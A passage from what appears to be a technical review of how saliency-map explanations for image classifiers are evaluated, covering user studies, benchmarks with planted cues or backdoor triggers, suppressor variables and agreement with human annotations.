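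Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Across both groups, participants did worst on the network's mistakes, correctly predicting only 37% of the cases in which it missed an animal and 47% of those in which it reported one that wasn't there.

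The maps did affect what people noticed. When participants listed features that the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% for those without maps. A saliency map cannot show that a network is sensitive to the contrast or brightness of the whole picture, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from such causes.

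Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 online participants:

1. A participant studies five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and a saliency map.
2. The maps disappear, and the participant predicts the classifier's answers for seven new photographs.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice with other photographs.
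4. Other participants do the same without maps, or with a control map that shows how conspicuous each part of the picture is and does not depend on the classifier.

The maps have to disappear because a map could give the answer away. A method that simply encoded the classifier's answer in its maps would otherwise get a perfect score. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is the ratio

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction, trained with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction, trained without maps})}$$

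After five examples of huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people trained without maps, a ratio of 1.39. The table gives the overall scores for all three sessions.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
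| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so even a coarse blob over the snow could reveal its rule. People could not tell the leaves apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins. Plain gradients gave no significant benefit for huskies but were among the best methods for leaves. No method helped with the foxes, which the classifier often confused.

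Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer does not learn whether the classifier responds to their pointed tips or their broad bases. Methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two categories, which supports this explanation. This evidence is only suggestive because the three tasks also differed in other ways.

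The team also checked whether maps with better deletion scores were more useful, and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. This shows that a good deletion score is a poor reason to expect a map to help anyone. It does not show that faithful maps are less useful, because deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay users a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap, while others saw three training photographs from the predicted category that the classifier treated as most similar to the picture.

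One of the heatmaps came from a program that, like the hypothetical one that outlines any cow, highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Another came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small regions that give the predicted class a high score. Some of the photographs had tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier.

| What users saw besides the label | Right about everyday objects | Right about dog breeds |
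|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and conspicuous-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another on everyday objects. On unaltered photographs of such objects, users with heatmaps beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, and users with only the confidence score beat it by 4. One of these heatmaps, the conspicuous-object map, contains no information about the classifier, so heatmaps may help partly by directing people's attention to the object.

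Nguyen and colleagues also compared localisation scores with users' accuracy on the photographs the classifier had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union and 0.21 for the pointing game, so neither score accounts for more than about 5% of the variation. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, were between −0.12 and 0.07. A map's overlap with a human-drawn box is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will help someone accept a correct label. The comparison left out the photographs the classifier had mislabelled, where help matters more.

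Experience with the methods did not obviously make heatmaps more useful. In a separate test with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68% and the six who used similar photographs averaged 77%. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) recruited 950 participants for *HIVE* and hid the category names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants saw an image of a bird, a single prediction and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The explanations made most predictions seem believable but hardly helped people tell which were right.

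In a second task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own map. When the classifier was right, they picked the correct answer from Grad-CAM maps 71.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When it was wrong, they picked the correct answer only 26.4% of the time, but they could still identify the classifier's choice in 53.6% of those cases. The maps therefore contained some information about which answer the classifier had chosen but did not reveal that the choice was wrong.

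Even so, participants liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it, depending on how risky the application was. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred and trusted an interface that made them perform worse.

A persuasive map can raise accuracy without being informative. Suppose people without a map accept 80% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. A persuasive map then leads them to accept everything:

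| Share of the model's answers that are correct | People's accuracy without the map | People's accuracy with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

The same map looks helpful in one experiment and harmful in the other, so researchers need to report results separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers, as *HIVE* does.

### Helping people label pictures

In the third kind of task, people judge the picture itself. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, asked 62 online workers whether faces looked angry or happy. The workers first saw only the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest, then saw more in steps, up to 60%. They could also answer "I don't know".

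Workers were most accurate with Guided Backprop, less accurate with LRP, and least accurate with plain gradients. The difference was largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. But no method was clearly best when the network the maps were meant to explain labelled the same partly hidden faces. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, give a shorter account of what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

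Guided Backprop's maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The maps tend to trace edges, and the edges of a mouth probably help people read an expression whether or not the network used them. The workers' success is therefore weak evidence that the maps explain the network.

Workers also repeated the network's mistakes more often with Guided Backprop. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the model too readily. But the screen showed only the partly hidden face and the answer buttons, so workers could not copy the network's answer. A simpler explanation may be that they chose "I don't know" less often with Guided Backprop, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

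*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heatmaps improved professionals' performance in two randomised experiments, in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. All participants saw the AI's score, and some also saw a heatmap. These professionals could look at a highlighted spot and judge for themselves whether it contained a defect or a lesion, whereas someone who knows little about dogs cannot check a breed label in the same way.

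### How the display changes people's judgements

People see a saliency map as a coloured picture, and designers can draw the same grid of numbers in different ways. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) divided 90 people into three groups, with each group seeing Grad-CAM maps in one form: heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks. Binary masks show only the parts of the picture where the map's values are above a threshold. Participants saw nine versions of each map with different settings, such as the threshold, and selected all those that captured the object well.

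People accepted more versions when the map overlapped more with the object, but the increase was about twice as steep for heatmaps and contours as for masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The heatmap used dimmer colours for the less important areas around the bear, so the viewer could discount them, whereas a mask shows every area above the threshold as equally important.

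On average, people also accepted more of the nine versions when the map spilled past the object (3.6) than when it fell short (2.4). Mohseni and colleagues' raters had the same preference. A researcher could therefore improve a method's ratings by changing the colours or the threshold, without making the underlying map more accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether maps fitted objects, so their results do not show which display best helps people predict a model's output or find its errors.

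### Do the older results apply to current models?

Recent user studies still mix performance tests with questions about preference. *VisionLogic* (2025) has people learn from explanations and then predict a model's answers without them, and compares their predictions with a control group's. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people identified the object a model's heatmap pointed to without knowing the text prompt behind it. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tests performance and asks about preference. Its 43 participants named an object from the part of the picture a map left visible, then chose the clearest map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated the maps' sufficiency and their own trust in the model's answer.

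*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. It tests a model that marks where on a page it found its answer. Participants reliably distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones and could often work out the answer from the marked region alone. Like the radiologists, they could check the evidence themselves, in this case by reading it. The questionnaire also asked whether the marked regions matched what the model relied on, which participants had no way of knowing.

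These studies use different tasks and models from the older ones, so they do not show whether the older figures still hold. The older experiments mostly used convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to newer networks in several ways, and that the resulting heatmaps do not all explain the same thing. The results of a user study of one version may therefore not apply to another.

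Some of the difficulties do not depend on the network, however. A heatmap of a current model still shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and people may still too readily believe an answer that comes with an explanation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes the evidence that heatmaps can reveal hidden errors as thin. It cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

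### Useful to whom, and for what?

One objection to judging maps by their usefulness is that usefulness varies with the user and the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that maps sometimes helped, but in many cases made no difference or did harm. When people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers, maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, whereas when people had to judge the image with the AI's help, maps usually helped only if the AI was right. The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect.

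Researchers who favour user studies can reply that explanations are meant to help people do something, so their value should depend on who uses them and why. This is a good reply if the claim is specific. The husky experiment supports the claim that Grad-CAM helps lay people discover that a classifier relies on the background. It does not show that Grad-CAM is useful in general, and the fox experiment is evidence against that. A benchmark that ranks methods by usefulness should therefore specify the users and the task, and include people who see no map.

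Despite this reply, usefulness does not measure faithfulness. A map of the foxes' ears could be faithful but useless if the viewer could not tell which feature of the ears mattered. An unfaithful map could also help a radiologist as much as a faithful one, for example if it came from a lesion detector unrelated to the AI and highlighted a lesion on an X-ray.

Hiding the maps during the test, as Colin and colleagues do, makes it harder for an unfaithful map to succeed, but not impossible. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains grass, and every grassy field in the photographs has a fence. An unfaithful map highlights the fences. People who study it will learn that a fence means "cow", and they will predict the classifier's answers perfectly as long as fences and grass appear together. But if the developers trust the map and retrain the classifier with photographs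 of grassy fields that have cows but no fences, the classifier will still rely on the grass.

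## Can researchers build cases where the right map is known?

The developers who trusted a map of fences went wrong because they had no independent way of knowing that the classifier relied on grass. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a model will rely on. They put a planted cue into the images, meaning a feature they control, and use its location as ground truth in place of human opinion:

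1. Make images in which only one feature predicts the label. For example, draw a small white square on half of a set of cow and horse photographs, and label a picture 1 if it has a square, whatever the animal.
2. Train a classifier on these images.
3. Add or remove the square without changing anything else, and check that the answer changes. Then swap the animal and check that it doesn't.
4. Make saliency maps and see whether they highlight the square.

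The third step is needed because high accuracy alone doesn't show which features a classifier uses. If all the cows had squares and none of the horses did, a classifier could get every picture right by using the animal, the square or both, so researchers wouldn't know which map to expect.

### Boxes and letters

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) followed these steps in the SMERF benchmark, described in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determines the label. The team can generate any number of images that differ in a single object, which lets them confirm that the trained network follows the rule.

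Two of the seven rules are simple and depend on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is there". The other five involve several objects. For example, the small box decides the answer if the large box is present, and otherwise the letter does. A map passes if more than half of its total value lies on the objects that matter for that picture.

Most of the ten attribution methods passed on average under the simple rules, though plain gradients and Guided Backprop did not. Scores fell when irrelevant objects appeared, even though the rule was the same. Under the complex rules, only a version of LRP passed for every combination of objects, and only on the rule "answer 1 if both boxes are there". Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

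Even with this much control, the correct map can be debatable. If the rule requires both boxes and the picture has only the large one, the answer is 0 because the small box is missing, and a map cannot highlight something that isn't there. Kim and colleagues treat no object as relevant in such pictures.

### Questions about a scene

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used more realistic images. Software renders 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the software places the sphere, it can produce the reference map automatically. A different question about the same scene has a different reference map, which exposes methods that highlight whatever stands out. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions that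 are each about one object, and 100,000 complex questions.

For complex questions, Arras and colleagues found no single way to define the relevant objects. In one example, the program that computes the answer picks out the shiny objects, then a small brown sphere among them, then the other objects of the same size. The reference map could include only the sphere, the sphere plus the objects of its size, or everything the program selected. The benchmark provides all three versions.

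The references also come from the scene and the question, without testing how changes to the scene affect the network's output. A network that answers correctly must use information from the sphere, but it may also use information from the other objects to rule them out.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where Samek works, reports that LRP was among the best methods. Samek helped invent LRP, which is a reason to want a replication, although the data and code are public. For each method, the team tried several variants and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result. The scores are therefore higher than a user should expect without reference maps to tune against.

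### Birds with removable parts

A reference map usually shows which parts of an image mattered but not how much. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) also measured how much each part mattered. They designed 50 cartoon-like bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To measure how much the beak mattered to a network, they rendered the same bird without a beak and recorded how far the score for its species fell. The training set included birds with missing parts, so these altered images resembled ones the network was trained on, unlike images with the grey patches used in deletion tests.

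The correctness score compares the order of these drops with the order of the parts in the saliency map. With $\rho$ as the average rank correlation over the test images, it is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of 0.8 therefore gives a score of 0.9, and maps with no information would average 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Many found the important parts, but all were weak on correctness, so their maps did not accurately show how much each part mattered. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

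As the team acknowledges, removing one part at a time fully measures each part's importance only if the network handles the parts separately. A few of the five parts are often enough to identify a species, so redundant evidence is still a problem, even though FunnyBirds makes ablation much cleaner.

### Mosaics of ordinary photographs

Mosaics let researchers use real photographs and existing classifiers. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) built each mosaic from four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class such as "tabby cat" and two from other classes. They assumed that evidence for "tabby" is mostly in the photographs of tabbies. Their main score, taken from earlier work by Arias-Duart and colleagues, is the share of a map's positive value that lies in those two photographs. A random map would score about 0.5.

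A mosaic doesn't penalise a map for highlighting context. If the classifier recognises a cow by the grass, the grass is in the same quarter as the cow, so a map that highlights it still scores well. But the score doesn't show where in that quarter the evidence lies, so a map that highlights a single pixel would score perfectly if the pixel was in the right photograph.

The assumption works best when the classes look very different. Scores were high for cats against sports cars and much lower for Bernese against Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which have similar coats. Part of a Greater Swiss mountain dog may be evidence for "Bernese", so a map that highlights it could be faithful. A low score may also result from classifier errors, so Fresz and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy too. They also describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, who gave each quarter its own output. An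 output connected to only one photograph cannot depend on the others, so its map is wrong if it highlights any of them.

### Hidden triggers

Attackers can also plant cues by adding a small patch, called a trigger, to some training pictures and giving those pictures a false label. The trained network then outputs that label whenever a picture contains the patch. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on such networks, using pictures with triggers. They measured the average pixel-by-pixel difference between each map and a reference that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

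Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one did worse than a blank map almost every time. The exception was a simple method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper.

Casper and colleagues warn that a map can do worse than the blank one and still be informative. Suppose the trigger fills 4 of 100 cells. The blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those cells, for an average difference of 0.04. Another map gives the trigger its full value of 1 but also gives the other 96 cells a faint value of 0.05. Its average difference is $96 \times 0.05 / 100 = 0.048$, which is worse, although anyone looking at the map would spot the trigger at once. They also point out that the blank map is easy to beat, since a map that highlights one pixel of the trigger and nothing else does better. The result shows that most of the maps had a lot of value in the wrong places, but not that people would have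 missed the trigger.

### Finding the cue for the wrong reason

A map that highlights the planted cue may do so only because the cue is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained three kinds of network:

- one on pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- one with the watermark on half of each
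- one without any watermarks

The first kind of network used the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second kind scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

Clark and colleagues then tested all the networks on the same pictures, with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance five attribution methods assigned to the watermark's area relative to the whole picture. Adding the watermark sharply raised the area's relative importance for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been a clue to the animal during training accounted for at most 3%.

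If the team had trained only the first kind of network, all five methods would have seemed to pass. A planted-cue test therefore needs a control network that has not learned the cue. Two of the five methods were versions of LRP with the same settings as a well-known study whose heatmaps highlighted a source tag in photographs of horses, so the result also weakens that success story. The conclusion about the tag still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the images.

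All five methods in the study pass signals back through the network, so the result may not hold for occlusion or Grad-CAM. The team also ignored the sign of the values, which may have hidden a difference between the networks. Some of the importance given to an uninformative watermark could be correct, because a network may need to detect the watermark to discount its effect on the fur underneath.

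### Should a map mark a pixel that carries only noise?

Suppose a classifier has to tell pale cows from dark ones. A pixel on the coat can be bright because the coat is pale or because the sun is out. The brightness of a pixel on the wall behind the cow depends only on the sunlight. The best classifier subtracts the wall pixel's brightness from the coat pixel's. Statisticians call the wall pixel a suppressor variable, because it is unrelated to the label but helps remove noise from a variable that is related.

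Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the simplest version. Let $z$ be the class, $+1$ for pale and $-1$ for dark, and let $\eta$ be the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

| Cow | Noise | Coat pixel $x_1$ | Wall pixel $x_2$ | Output $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
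| Dark | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The model is always right. With only the coat pixel, it would misclassify the second cow as pale, and with only the wall pixel, it could do no better than chance.

There is a strong case for marking the wall pixel. Setting it to 0 in the second picture changes the output from −1 to 0.5 and reverses the answer. The widely used sensitivity principle of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a map to give some importance to any feature that changes the prediction when it alone changes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that a model's performance can depend on interactions between variables that nobody can see by looking at each one separately. A developer would also want to know that dirt on the wall could make the classifier fail.

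Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a map should not mark it. They think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people who read maps assume that it is. They give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who saw "age" highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model considers older people more likely to be ill.

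Haufe and colleagues even question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. Editing the wall pixel alone changes the output, but when the sun comes out, the coat and wall pixels brighten by the same amount and the output stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about which of these changes matters.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds that each option in its title is preferable in some settings. Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice within methods based on Shapley values, the game theory rule behind SHAP. One version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a set value, and the other measures how the expected prediction changes once someone has observed the feature. The two agree only when the features are independent, which pixels in a photograph rarely are.

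Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor some importance. So does a simple deletion test, because the model makes larger errors without it. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't help, since in some versions of the problem the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature. Some methods that draw on the training data do give it zero. One of them measures how each pixel varies together with the output:

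$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, f) = \operatorname{Cov}(z + \eta,\, z) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_2, f) = \operatorname{Cov}(\eta,\, z) = 0$$

If a faithful map is one that shows what the model relied on, it should include the wall pixel, but a map of which parts of the picture are evidence of a pale coat should leave it out. A benchmark's designers have to choose in advance which kind of map counts as correct. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), which plants block shapes in images and includes non-linear rules, counts importance on pure suppressors as an error, so it would penalise a method for correctly reporting that a network subtracts the background.

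### Using known answers to check the automatic tests

Researchers can also use known answers to test which automatic metrics for saliency maps are reliable. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every shape gets the same mix of backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the class. The team trained four networks to about 99% accuracy, made maps with ten methods, and measured how closely each map matched the shape. They checked which automatic metrics gave high scores to the maps that matched best, and repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using that dataset's own scores as the standard.

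Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the known answer on both datasets. On the shapes, the best metric was ARCC, which the paper introduces. It combines the ROAD score $R$ with the map's stability $H$ and its complexity $C$, which is higher when the map highlights more of the picture:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{R} + \dfrac{1}{H} + \dfrac{1}{1 - C}}$$

Like deletion and insertion, ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. In one example, raising a map's low values without changing their order left the ROAD score at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. But on FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

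The poor result for Average Drop is convincing because it holds on two quite different datasets. The evidence for ARCC is weaker because ARCC rewards compact maps, and many shapes in the paper's own dataset are small, so the correct maps are compact too. ARCC might do worse when a model uses evidence from all over the picture. The paper says that including the background in a map is "definitely an error", but the suppressor example suggests otherwise. A network also has to check whether the background shows through the middle of a circle to tell an empty one from a filled one.

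### Known edits in real photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tried something similar on real photographs. They built a detector for AI-generated images in marketplace reviews, where people can use fake photographs of damaged goods to claim refunds. They tested saliency maps of the detector on 200 of their 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region. They measured how much the detector's score fell when they blurred the patches a map highlighted, compared with patches from a random map. They also measured average precision, which is high if the map ranks edited pixels above unedited ones.

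| Map | Advantage over random when blurred | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| The team's own combined map | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Fixed central blob | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.462 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.183 |
| Random | – | 0.170 |

Twelve of the 15 methods beat the random map on the first measure, and the other three were all related to Grad-CAM. The two measures ranked the methods very differently. Occlusion found patches that affected the detector, but those patches matched the edits poorly. The central blob, which does not use the detector, matched the edits as well as any method.

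Researchers know where each photograph was edited, but not what the detector relied on. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so it apparently missed the edit in most of them. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the region they were asked to edit. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region, though for the other two the median was about 1% or less. A map that highlights these pixels could correctly show what the detector used and still lose points.

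Results also depended on the detector. An earlier version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and none of its saliency maps beat a random map. Kuturin and colleagues explain that the detector's output hardly changed whatever they blurred, which left little to measure. They add that even the maps that passed did so on only one test with one kind of filling, and they don't claim that any of them is faithful.

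### From built cases to ordinary photographs

The main doubt about all these designs is whether their results carry over to ordinary photographs and larger models. When Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods' worst scores fell far below the passing mark, even under the simple rules. They conclude that a method's SMERF score is roughly an upper bound on how well it will do in practice. Part of the reason may be that methods that multiply gradients by pixel values automatically give black pixels no importance, which raises their scores on a black background.

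Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, tried realistic backgrounds and textured bird parts, found that their results hardly changed, and kept the simpler images. The two findings are compatible because the correctness score for the birds compares parts only with one another, so stray values on the background don't affect it. Hesse and colleagues still recommend testing methods on natural images as well.

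Failures on built cases are usually more informative than successes. If a method can't show which of two white boxes a small network relied on, researchers have little reason to trust it on a street scene. But the artificial images may themselves cause a failure. SMERF's small box is only 4 pixels wide, so a coarse method such as Grad-CAM might blur it into its surroundings yet work well on a cow that fills half the picture.

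Success in these tests is harder to generalise because planted cues are usually small, sharply defined and the only evidence available. A model trained on ordinary photographs can recognise a cow from its head, outline, coat and the field, using these cues together and partly interchangeably. Most of the networks tested were also small by current standards. Researchers can't control what a large model learns from billions of web images, but they can train it further on pictures with a planted cue and check that it has learned to use the cue. This would test the method on a model of realistic size, but it would not show whether the method's maps of cows were right before the extra training, when the model relied on evidence nobody had planted.

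## When is agreement with people worth measuring?

If tests with planted cues and ablation give researchers good reason to trust an attribution method on a particular network, they can use its saliency maps to examine that network. For example, if ablation has confirmed that a map of the cow photograph is right, and the map mostly highlights the grass, its poor match with the outline of the cow counts against the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues used maps in this way when they found that their network distinguished doctors from nurses by their faces and hairstyles.

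The localisation score is calculated exactly as before, but it can be used to answer two new questions. Vision scientists who hope to use a classifier as a model of human vision want to know whether it relies on the same evidence as people. Developers and doctors want to know whether it relies on what it should, meaning evidence that will still be there when the pictures change. The two answers can differ for the same classifier. The *MAPS* experiments suggest that surroundings affect human recognition, so a classifier that makes some use of the grass around a cow may be more like a person than one that ignores it. The one that ignores the grass would still be the better choice for a farmer who wants to count cows in a barn.

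### Sorting agreements and disagreements

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, designed a set of measures for examining models in this way. They reduce the saliency map to a set of highlighted pixels, $S$, and compare it with the set that people marked, $G$. Alongside intersection over union, they calculate two simpler fractions:

$$\text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

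Ground truth coverage is recall, and saliency coverage is precision. Suppose the cow fills 20 cells of the grid and a map highlights only 5 cells, all on the head. Its saliency coverage is 1, but its ground truth coverage is 0.25. Another map highlights the whole cow and 20 cells of grass, which gives a ground truth coverage of 1 and a saliency coverage of 0.5. Intersection over union is 0.25 for the first map and 0.5 for the second. From those two scores alone, a reader could not tell that one model used part of the animal and the other used the animal and its surroundings.

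Boggust and colleagues combine the measures with whether the model's answer was right, which gives eight cases. Their examples use ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes and LIME maps.

| Highlighted region | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the marked region | Human aligned: a trailer truck | Confuser: "motor scooter" for a picture labelled "moped" |
| Part of the marked region | Sufficient subset: only the tyre of a tractor | Insufficient subset: "whippet" for two dogs in a shopping cart |
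| The marked region and more | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: "harvester" for a truck beside a field |
| Mostly outside the marked region | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: "church" for a moped in front of one |

The cases need different responses. The moped picture probably needs a better label, while the helmet suggests that the model may miss a snowmobile whose rider is bareheaded. But the boundaries between the cases depend on the analyst's cut-offs. Intersection over union is never higher than either of the other two measures, so a map that covers only the cow's head also has a low intersection over union and could end up in the bottom row.

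In one case study, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes reviewing a skin cancer classifier's results, sorted into these cases, with outlines of the lesions as the references. The dermatologist began to trust the classifier when the map covered the lesion and the answer was right. Maps that included the surrounding skin were not necessarily a bad sign, because cancerous cells can extend beyond a lesion's visible edge. But many maps highlighted skin far from the lesion or artefacts that appeared only in the benign images. After seeing how many of these there were, the dermatologist said they would discard the model.

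That verdict is sensible if the maps were right. But the maps came from LIME, which can be wrong, and Boggust and colleagues treat the fidelity of attribution methods as a separate problem. Removing the artefacts from the photographs and rerunning the classifier would show whether it had used them.

### One score for a whole model

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan score how well saliency maps agree with human judgement, average the scores over a whole dataset, and report the result next to the model's accuracy. The aim is to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons, without having to guess those reasons in advance.

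They first tried this with handwritten digits, putting a small coloured square in the corner of every image. They trained one network on images where the square's colour indicated the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on images where the colour indicated the digit. The highest point of the gradient map was on the digit in 70% of images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 5% for the network trained with indicative colours. When the colours no longer matched the digits, the second of these networks fell to 46% accuracy, which confirmed that it had relied on the colours.

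In a similar experiment, networks learned to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling. In one training set, nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others were blond. The network trained on it was 94% accurate on test photographs with the same bias and 66% accurate on balanced ones. Its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth. A network trained on balanced photographs was about 92% accurate on both sets, and its maps peaked on the mouth 26% of the time.

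It would be easy to conclude that a score near zero reveals a biased model. But Bang and colleagues also trained three copies of the smile network on the balanced photographs and scored them against several parts of the face:

| Network | Accuracy | Map peaks on the mouth | Map peaks on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84% | 2% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54% |
| C | 93% | 39% | 30% |

Network B's saliency maps almost never peaked on the mouth either, although its training data did not link hair colour with smiling. Judging by the mouth alone would have made it look as suspicious as the biased network. But a smile also changes the cheeks and the area around the nose, so network B may have been using good evidence that the mouth annotation left out. A low score is therefore a reason to look further, and its meaning depends on whether the annotation includes all the acceptable evidence.

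Bang and colleagues point out that averaging over many images reduces the effect of occasional mistakes in the maps. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a mistake that an attribution method makes every time.

### Do more accurate models agree less with people?

The largest comparisons of this kind use the annotations from ClickMe, the game in which players paint the most informative parts of a photograph. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* compares them with gradient maps from 84 networks. The score for a network is the average rank correlation between its maps and people's annotations, divided by 0.66, which is the correlation between the annotations of two random halves of the players:

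$$\text{human alignment} = \frac{\bar{\rho}_{\text{model, people}}}{0.66}$$

A network scores 100% if its maps match people's annotations as well as the annotations from one half of the players match those from the other half. The highest-scoring network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate of the 84 networks, a ConvNext, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It scored 22% on alignment, no better than BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly.

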